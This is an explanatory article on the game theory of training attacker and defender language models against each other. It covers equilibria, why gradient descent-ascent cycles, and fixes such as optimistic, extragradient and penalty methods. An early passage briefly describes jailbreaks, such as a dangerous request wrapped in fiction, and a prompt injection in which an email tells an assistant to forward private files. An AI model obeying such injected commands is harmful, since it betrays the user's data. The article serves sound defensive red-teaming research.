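# Which equilibrium gradient training reaches when an attacker model and a defender model are trained against each other

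## The attacker-defender game and the outcomes training could reach

Attacker-defender training is a way to make a language model harder to misuse. One model learns to write attacks while another learns to withstand them, and each trains against the current version of the other. The idea comes from work on images, where researchers have trained pairs of neural networks against each other since the mid-2010s.

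Safety teams often justify training an attacker and a defender against each other by the equilibrium the pair should reach. Loosely, an equilibrium is a state in which neither model can do better by changing on its own, so the attacker can't improve against that defender. Nearly all such models learn by gradient training, which corrects them in many small steps, but this isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. It can cycle without settling, or stop where one model is far from its best. Where it stops can depend on which model learns faster.

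The attacks are mostly jailbreaks and prompt injections. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by whose wishes the attack overrides. A user who jailbreaks a model is working against its developer, for instance by wrapping a request for dangerous instructions in fiction. In a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user, for instance by hiding a command to forward private files in an email that the user's AI assistant will read. Injections are possible because language models do not receive instructions and data through separate channels, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) explains.

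Red-teaming is the organised search for such weaknesses. In automated red-teaming, a program, often a second language model, proposes an attack, receives a score for how well it worked and tries again. If training also uses the scores to update the second model's parameters, and the model under attack is learning too, the result is a game between two learners.

Let x be the defender's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and let y be the attacker's. The attack payoff f(x, y) is the average harm that attacker y achieves against defender x. It is often measured by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour. The defender minimises f and the attacker maximises it. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Many training loops add a reward that matters to only one player, such as credit for staying helpful,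 so their games are not quite zero-sum.

### Why the order of moves matters

Suppose each player has only two options. The defender can harden itself against role-play attacks or against attacks in encoded text, and the attacker can use either kind. This made-up table gives the percentage of attacks that succeed.

| | Attacker uses role-play | Attacker uses encoded text |
|---|---|---|
| Defender hardens against role-play | 10 | 60 |
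| Defender hardens against encoded text | 70 | 20 |

The outcome depends on which player chooses first. If the defender chooses first and the attacker sees the choice, the defender compares the worst entry in each row, 60 and 70, and picks the row with 60. If the attacker chooses first and the defender sees the choice, the attacker compares the lowest entry in each column, 10 and 20, and picks the column with 20.

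A Stackelberg equilibrium is the outcome when a leader commits to a strategy first, foreseeing that a follower will observe it and respond as well as it can. A Nash equilibrium has no order of play and is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. The table has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, which pick one option for certain. Where the figure is 10, the attacker gains by switching to encoded text, which raises it to 60. The defender would then switch and lower it to 20, the attacker would return to role-play and raise it to 70, and the defender would switch back, returning it to 10.

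Randomising removes this difficulty. A mixed strategy gives each option a probability. If the defender picks each kind of hardening half the time, role-play succeeds (10 + 70)/2 = 40 per cent of the time and encoded text succeeds (60 + 20)/2 = 40 per cent of the time. If the attacker uses role-play 40 per cent of the time and encoded text otherwise, its success rate is also 40 per cent against either defence. Neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium, and it no longer matters who announces its probabilities first.

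The numbers are not special. The minimax theorem, which goes back to von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, covers every finite zero-sum game with mixed strategies. Write A for the payoff table and, for this one formula, p and q for the defender's and the attacker's vectors of probabilities. Then

min over p of max over q of pᵀAq = max over q of min over p of pᵀAq.

The expression pᵀAq is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each player's probabilities when the other's are held fixed. The left side is the defender's loss when it leads, and the right side is its loss when it follows. When the theorem's conditions don't hold, the left side can be larger than the right but never smaller, so following is never a disadvantage in a zero-sum game. *The Mysteries of Security Games (2016)* describes the same equivalence for bilinear zero-sum games more generally, where the Nash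 and Stackelberg solutions have equal payoffs and each game has a single value.

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) gives a practical setting for this result. Police at Los Angeles airport randomise their checkpoints, and an attacker may watch for weeks before acting, learning the probabilities but not where the police will be on a given morning. If the two sides' goals are exact opposites, being watched does not put the police at a disadvantage. The paper also shows that the equivalence can fail when the goals are not opposites.

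### What changes with network weights

The minimax theorem extends from probability tables to payoffs that are convex in x and concave in y. Convexity in x means that averaging two defenders' parameters gives a defender that allows no more harm than the two allow on average. Concavity in y means that averaging two attackers' parameters gives an attacker that does at least as much harm as the two do on average.

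When the players are neural networks, f is not concave in the attacker's weights, and nothing guarantees that it is convex in the defender's. Reordering the attacker's hidden units, along with their connections, gives a different parameter vector that computes the same function. Averaging the two vectors usually produces a much worse network, perhaps one that writes gibberish, but concavity would require the averaged network to attack at least as well as the original.

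In a simple example, the defender picks a number x and the attacker picks a number y, both between 0 and 1. The defender's loss is f(x, y) = (x − y)², so the defender wants to match the attacker and the attacker wants to get away. This loss is convex in x but not concave in y, so the order of play can matter. If the defender goes first, its best choice is ½ and it loses ¼, but if it goes second, it can copy the attacker and lose nothing. Randomising closes the gap here too, because an attacker that goes first can pick 0 or 1 by a coin toss the defender can't see and get ¼ on average.

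In principle, the same remedy works for networks. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan note in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019) that for any continuous payoff on closed, bounded parameter sets, the value is the same whichever player moves first, provided that both may randomise. But the players would have to randomise over whole parameter vectors, so the defender would be a random choice among networks. Jin and colleagues calculate how many networks are enough to come close to the best random mixture, and that number grows in proportion to the number of parameters in the attacker. This is impractical with billions of parameters, and training usually produces a single set of weights.

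A language model does randomise in a weaker sense, since it samples its words. Expected harm in a single exchange is bilinear in the probabilities of each prompt and of each reply given the prompt, so the minimax theorem applies. However, gradient training cannot adjust those probabilities one by one, because each weight it changes affects the replies to many prompts at once.

### Local equilibria and how to recognise them

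A point (x₀, y₀) is a Nash equilibrium if, for every x and y,

f(x₀, y) ≤ f(x₀, y₀) ≤ f(x, y₀).

Finding such a point for a general f is NP-hard, so researchers use local versions, in which each player considers only small changes. A local Nash equilibrium satisfies the inequalities above for all x and y within some small distance δ of the point.

For the Stackelberg equilibrium with the defender as leader, define φ(x) as the maximum of f(x, y) over y, the harm that the best possible attacker does to defender x. The leader minimises φ. Jin and colleagues call the result a global minimax point, and it always exists when f is continuous and the parameter sets are closed and bounded. Its local form is the local minimax point. It requires a function h(δ), shrinking to zero along with δ, such that for all x and y within δ of the point,

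f(x₀, y) ≤ f(x₀, y₀) ≤ max of f(x, y′) over all y′ within h(δ) of y₀.

Unlike the Nash condition, this condition compares the defender's present harm with the harm after the defender moves to x and the attacker adjusts, which is the right-hand side.

Each concept has a test based on derivatives. In these tests, f_x and f_y are the gradients of f, and f_xx, f_xy, f_yx and f_yy are its blocks of second derivatives. S is f_xx − f_xy f_yy⁻¹ f_yx. For a matrix, "> 0" means upward curvature in every direction and "< 0" means downward curvature in every direction.

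| | First-order condition | Necessary second-order condition | Sufficient second-order condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Nash equilibrium | f_x = 0 and f_y = 0 | f_xx ≥ 0 and f_yy ≤ 0 | f_xx > 0 and f_yy < 0 |
| Local minimax point | f_x = 0 and f_y = 0 | f_yy ≤ 0 and, if f_yy < 0, also S ≥ 0 | f_yy < 0 and S > 0 |

S is the curvature of f as the defender changes x and the attacker makes its best reply. Near the point, that reply r(x) satisfies f_y(x, r(x)) = 0. Differentiating this equation gives r′ = −f_yy⁻¹ f_yx, the rate at which the attacker's reply changes with x. Substituting r(x) for y in f and differentiating twice then gives S.

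When f_yy < 0, the attacker's reply can only add to this curvature, so S is at least as large as f_xx. Every point that passes the sufficient test for Nash therefore also passes the one for minimax. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (Fiez and Ratliff, 2020) calls points that pass the strict Nash test differential Nash equilibria, and those that pass the strict minimax test differential Stackelberg equilibria. Both tests need second derivatives, which don't exist at kinks in the payoff. *Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2023) derives conditions for payoffs with kinks.

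In an example from Jin and colleagues, the origin is a local minimax point, with S = 10.5, but not a Nash equilibrium. The harm is f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y², where the defender chooses x and the attacker chooses y. If the attacker stays at y = 0, the harm is −x², so the defender can reduce it by moving in either direction. But if the attacker gives its best reply to x, which is y = 5x/2, the harm becomes 5.25x², so a defender that expects this reply stays at x = 0.

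Some payoffs have no pure Nash equilibrium, not even a local one. Jin and colleagues give the example f(x, y) = sin(x + y), where the defender chooses x to minimize f and the attacker chooses y to maximize it. Wherever both gradients vanish, the two second derivatives have the same sign, so one player is at its best point and the other at its worst. The game does have a solution with the defender as leader, but the defender gets its worst possible payoff, because the attacker can choose y to make the sine equal 1 whatever x is.

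Gradients can also vanish at a point that satisfies neither definition. If training converges to such a spurious fixed point, equilibrium arguments don't apply to the resulting defender.

The opposite failure is also possible, where the best defender is at a point where gradient training cannot settle. Jin and colleagues use f(x, y) = 0.2xy − cos y, where the defender chooses x between −1 and 1 and the attacker chooses y between −2π and 2π. At x = 0 the attacker has two equally good attacks, y = π and y = −π. Increasing x strengthens the attack near π, and decreasing x strengthens the attack near −π, so the defender's safest choice is x = 0. But the gradient in x is not zero against either attack alone, so a defender trained against only the current attacker will move away from x = 0.

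We also can't infer from a local equilibrium how well the defender would do against an attacker very different from the one it trained with. Exploitability measures how much more harm the attacker could cause, or how much harm the defender could avoid, by responding as well as possible to the other's finished strategy. For an attacker facing the finished defender x₀, it equals φ(x₀) − f(x₀, y₀). This difference is zero at a global Nash equilibrium or a global minimax point, but it can be large at a local one.

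### Two meanings of "first mover"

The phrase has two meanings in this field, and they point to different players.

In each exchange, the attacker writes a prompt, and the defender reads it and replies. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) model the exchange this way in *MAGIC* and aim for a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the defender's reply is the best available after every possible prompt, including prompts the attacker would never choose, and the attacker's prompts are the best ones given those replies.

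At deployment the defender moves first. Its developer fixes the weights and releases the model, and attackers then study it for as long as they like. Nasr and colleagues want safety evaluations to follow this order, with attackers that adapt to the defence and have plenty of computing power. Jin and colleagues describe adversarial training of image classifiers as a game with the same order, in which one player picks a classifier and the other then picks noise to mislead it.

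Authors who call one player the leader do not always make clear which meaning they intend. Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, call the defender the leader within the conversation. They start each round with the defender's response and treat the attacker's next prompt as the follower's move. In a conversation of many turns, a round could reasonably start with either player.

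If the defender could choose its reply to each prompt separately, the two orders would give the same result, because the rule "give the least harmful reply to whatever arrives" is both the best rule to commit to in advance and the best response once a prompt has arrived. A trained network can't choose its replies separately, because one set of weights produces them all. A change that blocks one attack may let another through or make the model refuse harmless requests. Attackers who arrive after training look for these compromises, so the order that matters for a released model's safety is the deployment order, min over x of max over y of f(x, y), in which x is chosen first.

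### Four update rules

Gradient descent-ascent (GDA) is the simplest way to train both players. The defender takes gradient steps to decrease f, and the attacker takes gradient steps to increase it. In the table, x and y are the current positions, x⁺ and y⁺ are the next ones, and η is a small step size.

| Rule | Defender's update | Attacker's update |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | x⁺ = x − η f_x(x, y) | y⁺ = y + η f_y(x, y) |
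| Alternating | x⁺ = x − η f_x(x, y) | y⁺ = y + η f_y(x⁺, y) |
| Two-timescale | x⁺ = x − η f_x(x, y) | y⁺ = y + τη f_y(x, y) |
| Long turns of near-best response | x⁺ = x − η f_x(x, y⁺) | any y⁺ with f(x, y⁺) within ε of φ(x) |

The simultaneous and alternating rules differ in one symbol, because the alternating rule computes the attacker's step from the defender's new position instead of its old one. This small change affects whether the pair spirals outward or stays within bounds.

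In the two-timescale rule, τ is the attacker's learning speed divided by the defender's. Jin and colleagues set the same ratio by slowing the defender down, and point out that for small steps this amounts to giving the attacker τ steps for each defender step. As τ grows, the attacker comes closer to finishing its reply before the defender moves again, which is the order of play the minimax definitions assume.

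Under the rule of long turns, the attacker trains until no other attacker could do more than ε better, and only then does the defender step. Jin and colleagues prove that this procedure does not cycle. For a defender picked at random from the run, the expected squared gradient of a smoothed version of φ shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps, down to a floor proportional to ε. This guarantees a near-stationary point of φ, which may not be its minimum. The proof also requires the attacker to perform within ε of the best possible attacker, a demanding assumption that an attacker stuck at a mediocre local optimum does not meet.

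In language-model loops, both players often take long turns. Wen and colleagues, for example, freeze the attacker while the defender takes many steps, then freeze the defender while the attacker does the same. This differs from the procedure in the last row of the table. A defender that trains for long against one frozen attacker approaches the best reply to that attacker rather than the minimum of φ. In the role-play example, players taking turns this way would cycle through the four cells indefinitely.

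Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, prove that no dynamics meeting a minimal set of requirements can lead to Nash equilibria in every game.

### From gradient descent-ascent to real training loops

GDA needs the gradient of f, and a language-model loop cannot compute it directly. Text consists of discrete tokens, words or pieces of words, so there is no smooth path from a judge's verdict on a text back to the weights of the model that wrote it. Most loops estimate the gradient from samples instead. The estimate, a policy gradient, rests on an identity:

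gradient of expected reward = expected value of (reward × gradient of the log-probability of the text).

In practice the model writes several texts, a judge scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring texts more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. In the loop of Wen and colleagues, which is typical, the player whose turn it is writes a group of texts from the same input. The loop subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It also clips the update, so a text earns no further credit once its probability has moved more than a set fraction from its old value. It then applies a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of a fixed reference model.

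Each of these techniques makes the training loop differ from GDA. Sampling adds noise, so the players keep moving even where the true gradient is zero. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges small differences in reward, so a single success in a large group can produce a large update to the attacker. Clipping limits how far a player moves in response to one batch of samples. The KL penalty changes the payoffs themselves by penalizing each player for moving away from its reference model, which shifts the point where the two players settle.

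Adaptive optimisers such as Adam also rescale each parameter's step according to the recent history of its gradients, so results about GDA describe a simplified model of these loops. The ratio τ in the theory can therefore differ from the ratio of the two learning rates in a configuration file. Two models with identical learning rates can learn at quite different speeds if one has noisier rewards, longer turns or a heavier KL penalty.

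## Matching pennies: why equal learners circle

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ. An attacker and a defender are in the same position when there are two styles of attack and the defender can guard well against only one at a time. Suppose an attack succeeds 10 per cent of the time when the defender is guarding against its style and 90 per cent of the time otherwise. At the only Nash equilibrium, the attacker uses each style half the time, the defender guards against each half the time, and half the attacks succeed.

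Let x be the probability that the defender guards against encoded text minus the probability that it guards against role-play. Let y be the probability that the attacker uses role-play minus the probability that it uses encoded text. Both numbers run from −1 to 1, and the success rate in per cent is 50 + 40xy. The 50 has no effect on gradients and a change of step size absorbs the 40, which leaves

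f(x, y) = xy,

with the equilibrium at x = 0, y = 0. Every zero-sum game with two options a side and no pure equilibrium reduces to this form. The earlier game with success rates of 10, 60, 70 and 20 per cent, for example, has the payoff 40 − 100(p − ½)(q − ⅖), where p is the probability of hardening against role-play and q the probability of using it.

The gradient of f is y for the defender and x for the attacker, so each player's direction depends only on the other's position. The players chase each other as in the earlier table, but gradually. With infinitely small steps, x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x. The squared distance from equilibrium, x² + y², then changes at the rate −2xy + 2xy = 0, so the pair moves in a circle around the equilibrium.

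### Simultaneous steps spiral outwards

Real training takes steps of finite size. Under simultaneous GDA with step size η,

x⁺ = x − ηy and y⁺ = y + ηx.

Squaring both and adding them, the cross terms cancel:

(x⁺)² + (y⁺)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

Each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, the distance grows about 1.6-fold in 100 steps and about 145-fold in 1,000. It grows because each step follows the tangent to the circle, and a tangent always leads outside the circle.

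Smaller steps slow the spiral without stopping it. One lap takes about 2π/η steps and multiplies the distance from equilibrium by about e^(πη), an increase of 37 per cent for η = 0.1 and 3 per cent for η = 0.01. If the attacker learns τ times as fast, the circle becomes an ellipse, but the strategies still spiral outward because each step multiplies τx² + y² by 1 + τη². *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (Shugart and Altschuler, 2025) proves that GDA fails to converge on every bilinear game with unbounded strategies if the step sizes are constant, or never negative, or equal for the two players, which covers nearly every schedule in use.

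Probabilities cannot grow without limit, so in the original game the spiral ends at the boundary, where each player uses almost entirely one style and then almost entirely the other. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, prove a similar result for multiplicative weights, a standard rule for learning probabilities. A player using this rule multiplies the probability of each option by a factor that grows exponentially with the option's payoff, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This amounts to adding payoffs to the scores that a softmax turns into probabilities, and a softmax is also the last stage of a language model. If the equilibrium gives every option a positive probability, the players move away from it and towards the boundary. The result also holds if the players have different step sizes, if the step sizes decrease, or if one player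 uses multiplicative weights and the other gradient descent.

### Alternating steps keep circling

Under the alternating rule, the attacker's update becomes y⁺ = y + ηx⁺. This rule leaves the quantity

Q = x² + y² − ηxy

unchanged. To check this, start with the new value of Q and substitute one update at a time. Since y⁺ − ηx⁺ = y, the terms (y⁺)² − ηx⁺y⁺ equal y⁺y, which is y² + ηx⁺y. The new Q is therefore x⁺(x⁺ + ηy) + y². Since x⁺ + ηy = x, this equals x⁺x + y² = x² − ηxy + y², the old Q.

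For η below 2, points with the same value of Q form an ellipse around the equilibrium, and the pair circles it endlessly. With η = 0.1, the ellipse is nearly round, and the distance from equilibrium stays within about 5 per cent of its starting value. At η = 2, the curve is no longer closed and the pair can escape.

Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, prove that for any payoff xᵀAy, the strategies of players who take turns updating stay bounded if the geometric mean of their two step sizes is below 2/‖A‖, where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix A can stretch a vector. The same argument gives a lower bound on the distance to the equilibrium, so a pair that starts away from it cannot converge to it. Physicists use the same alternating rule to simulate planetary orbits because it nearly conserves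 energy over long periods.

Circling also occurs with more than two options and with learning rules other than plain gradient steps. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, study "follow the regularized leader", a family of rules that includes multiplicative weights. Each player keeps a running total of what each option would have earned and plays the mixture that maximises this total minus a regulariser, a penalty that favours spreading probability over several options. They prove that, in continuous time, if some equilibrium gives every option a positive probability, almost every run returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, a property called Poincaré recurrence.

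The proof first shows that the dynamics preserve volume in the space of payoff differences, so a cloud of starting points can't shrink to a single point. It then shows that a conserved quantity, analogous to x² + y², keeps each run from escaping to infinity. By Poincaré's theorem, a system with both properties is recurrent. If some options appear in no equilibrium, the players drop them and circle among the rest. They are sure to settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is pure.

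The players circle whichever regulariser each one uses. The regulariser is a fixed amount set against a growing total of payoffs. A penalty added to the payoff to stabilise training has a quite different effect, because it acts at every step.

### The average converges, but developers ship the last model

Although the players under alternating GDA never reach the equilibrium, the average of their positions does. The defender's update says that ηy equals x − x⁺. Adding this up over T steps, all the intermediate positions cancel, and the attacker's average position is

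(x at the start − x at the end)/(ηT).

The numerator stays bounded while the denominator grows, so the average shrinks towards 0. The same argument holds for the defender. Under simultaneous GDA, the numerator grows exponentially, so the average does not converge either, as Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*. With η = 0.1, the average after 1,000 simultaneous steps is about 1.4 times as far from equilibrium as the starting point.

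A more general argument uses regret. The attacker's regret is the total harm that the best single strategy would have done over the whole run, minus the harm the attacker actually did. The defender's regret is the harm it suffered minus the harm it would have suffered with its best single strategy. Write x̄ and ȳ for the average strategies. Because f is linear in each player's strategy, the best fixed attack would have done T times the maximum of f(x̄, y), and the best fixed defence would have suffered T times the minimum of f(x, ȳ). When we add the two regrets, the actual harm cancels:

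max over y of f(x̄, y) − min over x of f(x, ȳ) = (attacker's regret + defender's regret)/T.

The left side is the duality gap, the sum of the two players' exploitability, which is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. If both regrets grow more slowly than T, the gap goes to zero. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) extends this classic result to networks of zero-sum games. Simultaneous GDA keeps regret growth below T when the strategies are bounded and the step size is proportional to 1/√T, and the gap then shrinks like 1/√T. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) improves this rate to 1/T for alternating GDA with bounded strategies, if some equilibrium gives every option a positive probability.

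This is little help to a developer who ships only the last model. Suppose training stops when x = 0.8. The defender then guards against encoded text 90 per cent of the time, and an attacker who always uses role-play succeeds 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent at the equilibrium. The developer may not notice the problem in the training log, because the success rate averaged over a lap is close to 50 per cent wherever the pair is circling.

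A developer could in principle deploy the average strategy by keeping every version of the defender and drawing one at random for each conversation. For large language models, Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, call storing and running all past versions prohibitively expensive. Averaging the weights into one network avoids that expense, but the proof no longer applies because it requires a payoff that is convex in the defender's parameters. This condition holds when the parameters are probabilities but can fail when they are network weights. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) concludes that averaging has no tangible benefit outside games with this kind of structure, and Shugart and Altschuler call averaged image generators nonsensical models. Weight averaging may still smooth out small fluctuations, but the theorem about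 average strategies gives no reason to expect it to produce an equilibrium.

### Anticipating the opponent

The alternative is to change the update so that the last iterate converges. A plain gradient step is a reply to where the opponent was, and by the time the player has moved, the opponent has moved too. Optimistic gradient descent-ascent corrects for this with a forecast. It takes the current gradient and adds the change since the previous step, on the assumption that the opponent will keep moving in the same way. Writing x⁻ and y⁻ for the previous positions, the updates for f = xy are

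x⁺ = x − η(2y − y⁻) and y⁺ = y + η(2x − x⁻).

In the last step y rose by about ηx, so the defender moves to roughly x − ηy − η²x. The −ηy term produces the circling motion, as before, while the −η²x term pulls the defender towards zero, and a matching term does the same for the attacker.

*Training GANs with Optimism* (Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) proves that the last iterate of the optimistic update converges in bilinear games, and *Interaction Matters* (2018) proves that it does so exponentially fast. The 2017 paper also tests the update on a very small generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces samples and a discriminator tries to tell them from real data. The generator had only to learn the mean of a normal distribution. Under GDA it circled the correct mean. Momentum, a penalty on the discriminator's gradient and extra discriminator steps all narrowed the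 cycle without removing it, whereas the optimistic update converged.

The extragradient method replaces the forecast with a trial step. Both players first compute where a normal step would take them:

x′ = x − ηy and y′ = y + ηx.

They then go back to their old positions and step again, using the gradients from the trial point:

x⁺ = x − ηy′ = x − ηy − η²x and y⁺ = y + ηx′ = y + ηx − η²y.

The inward pull is now exact. Gidel and colleagues show that each update multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is less than 1 for every η below 1. Each update requires two gradient computations, which in a language-model loop means generating and judging two batches of text. Gidel and colleagues avoid the second computation by reusing the gradient from the previous trial point, which gives the optimistic method again when the strategies are unbounded.

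Shugart and Altschuler also get convergence, using plain GDA with some of the steps reversed. In the first step the defender moves normally and the attacker moves down its gradient instead of up, giving x − hy and y − hx. In the second step the attacker moves normally and the defender reverses. Together the two steps turn x into (1 − h²)x and y into (1 − h²)y, so the circling cancels completely. This schedule fails when the gradients are not linear, and general convex-concave games need a randomised version. The result shows that GDA can converge on such games, contrary to a common belief, but it is not a recipe for training language models.

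### A penalty towards a reference point

A third remedy changes the payoffs. Suppose each player pays a quadratic cost for moving away from zero:

f(x, y) = xy + (β/2)(x² − y²).

The x² term is the defender's cost and the −y² term is the attacker's. Simultaneous GDA becomes

x⁺ = (1 − ηβ)x − ηy and y⁺ = (1 − ηβ)y + ηx.

The cross terms cancel as before, and each step multiplies the squared distance by

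(1 − ηβ)² + η² = 1 − 2ηβ + η²(1 + β²).

This is less than 1 exactly when η < 2β/(1 + β²). The penalty's inward pull is proportional to ηβ and the tangent step's outward push is proportional to η², so the pull is stronger when the steps are small enough. With β = 0.1, the limit on η is about 0.198. With β = 0.01, it is about 0.02, so a pair training at η = 0.1 still spirals outwards. A penalty therefore stabilises training only if its strength suits the learning rate.

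When β equals η, these updates are identical to the extragradient updates. In this game, a look-ahead step therefore has the same effect as a weak penalty centred on the equilibrium, but the look-ahead step doesn't require knowing where the equilibrium is in advance.

| Rule for f = xy, η = 0.1 | Squared distance multiplied each step by | Distance after 100 steps (start = 1) | After 1,000 steps |
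|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous GDA | 1 + η² | 1.6 | 145 |
| Alternating GDA | no steady factor | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Optimistic | (1 + √(1 − 4η²))/2, after the first few steps | 0.6 | 0.006 |
| Extragradient | 1 − η² + η⁴ | 0.6 | 0.007 |
| Simultaneous GDA with penalty β = 0.1 | 1 − 2ηβ + η²(1 + β²) | 0.6 | 0.007 |

The penalty in language-model training is usually the KL penalty, which is also roughly quadratic for small changes. Its centre, however, is the reference model, and there is no reason for that to be the equilibrium. Let the defender's reference point be a and the attacker's b, so that the penalty terms are (β/2)(x − a)² and −(β/2)(y − b)². Setting both gradients to zero gives

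x = β(βa − b)/(1 + β²) and y = β(a + βb)/(1 + β²).

For small β, the defender's shift is about −βb, so it depends mainly on the attacker's reference point and only slightly on the defender's own. Suppose β = 0.5, the reference attacker always uses role-play (b = 1) and the reference defender is already balanced (a = 0). Training then settles at x = −0.4, where the defender guards against role-play 70 per cent of the time and encoded text succeeds 66 per cent of the time. The defender learned to guard mainly against role-play because the penalty kept the attacker close to its reference strategy during training, but the penalty does not constrain attackers after release.

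One of two ways to remove this bias is to move the reference. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) builds on *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022), whose method adds a pull towards a reference point, or "magnet", to each update. Wang and colleagues train to the equilibrium of the penalised game, make the resulting model the new reference, and repeat. They prove that each new reference is closer to an equilibrium of the original game than the last one. In the game f = xy, each round multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by β/√(1 + β²), or about 0.45 for β = 0.5. A stronger penalty makes each round faster but requires more rounds. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) had already changed the rewards to make follow-the-regularized-leader dynamics converge, and recovered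 the original equilibrium when that equilibrium gave every option a positive probability.

The other way is to penalise only one player. Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Perturbation in Solving Bilinear Saddle-Point Optimization*, prove that if the penalty is below a threshold that depends on the game, the penalised player's equilibrium strategy is still an equilibrium strategy of the original game. In the two-style game, for example, the attacker can choose any y between −1 and 1, so the defender's worst-case harm is |x|, which has a sharp corner at zero. A weak quadratic penalty on the defender changes the slopes on either side of the corner but leaves the minimum at zero. Penalising both players rounds off the corner, so the minimum moves.

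Abe and colleagues tested this on a lopsided version of rock-paper-scissors. Plain GDA circled the equilibrium, a penalty on both players led to a point far from it, and the same penalty on only one player led to the equilibrium. For a safety team that wants a good defender, this suggests penalising only the defender. But the result comes from a bilinear game, and in a real training loop the attacker may also need a penalty to keep its text readable. AdvGame, a training loop for language-model attackers and defenders, combines a KL penalty with weight averaging.

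### Results on the last iterate since 2025

Most of the recent work on language models concerns preferences rather than attacks. In Nash learning from human feedback, two models answer the same prompt, and the payoff is the probability that people prefer the first answer. A population can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the game can have the same cycles as rock-paper-scissors. Zhou and colleagues apply the extragradient method to this game with a KL penalty. They prove that the last iterate converges linearly to the penalised equilibrium, meaning the error shrinks by a constant factor at each update. With noisy gradients, the error shrinks at the same rate until it reaches a floor. Their bound on that floor is proportional to the noise variance and rises steeply as the penalty weakens.

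Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, use an optimistic form of multiplicative weights without the penalty. They prove linear convergence to the original equilibrium after an initial phase in which the strategies oscillate. The proof assumes that some equilibrium gives every possible answer a positive probability. This is a strong assumption for text, since it rules out answers so bad that no equilibrium would include them. Cai and colleagues also cite a 2024 proof that, depending on the game, the last iterate of this algorithm can converge arbitrarily slowly, so no single rate holds for all games.

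Cai and colleagues get around this by having each player play its running average, so that the last iterate is itself the average. Because payoffs are linear in the strategies, each player can use successive payoffs to work out what it would have faced without the averaging, and it feeds that to an ordinary learning rule. After T rounds, the last iterate has an error proportional to (log d)/T, where d is the number of options. The error grows only logarithmically with d, which matters when there are very many options, as there are with text. But the method requires linear payoffs, so it can't turn an average of network weights into a good network.

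These rates assume that each player sees how well every option would have done. *The Harder Path* (2026) proves that when each player sees only the payoff of the option it tried, the last iterate cannot converge faster than T^(−1/4) in general, whereas the average can achieve T^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 1 per cent takes about 100 million rounds at the first rate and 10,000 at the second. The two-style game shows why. As the defender approaches x = 0, role-play and encoded text become equally effective, so the attacker has less and less to learn from.

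Seeing the opponent's moves removes much of this handicap. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) achieves a last-iterate rate of T^(−1/2) when each player also observes the opponent's actions. This information is usually available when both players are language models, because the same team runs both and records every prompt and reply. Abe and colleagues say that optimistic methods can still lose their last-iterate convergence when players must rely on noisy gradient estimates from samples. Even with exact gradients, *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) notes that the best attainable rate for bilinear zero-sum games is still not fully understood.

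## Two small games where the learning-speed ratio decides the outcome

In matching pennies, the players circle the equilibrium at every learning-speed ratio because each player's payoff is linear in its own parameter. Most payoffs are curved, so a player that is at its best against the current opponent tends to return to the equilibrium after a small disturbance, while a player at its worst tends to move away. When one player tends to return and the other tends to move away, the outcome depends on which learns faster, as measured by the timescale ratio τ, the attacker's learning speed divided by the defender's.

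Two quadratic games show this. In each, the defender picks a number x to lower the harm f, the attacker picks a number y to raise it, and both gradients vanish only at the origin:

game A: f(x, y) = −x²/2 + 2xy − y²/4

game B: f(x, y) = x²/2 + xy + y²/4

In game A, f_xx = −1, f_xy = 2 and f_yy = −½. When the attacker plays its best reply, the defender's curvature is S = −1 + 2 × 2 × 2 = 7. The origin is a local minimax point because f_yy is negative and S is positive, but not a Nash equilibrium, because f_xx is negative. In game B, f_xx = 1, f_xy = 1 and f_yy = ½. The attacker is at the minimum of its own payoff, so the origin is neither a Nash equilibrium nor a local minimax point.

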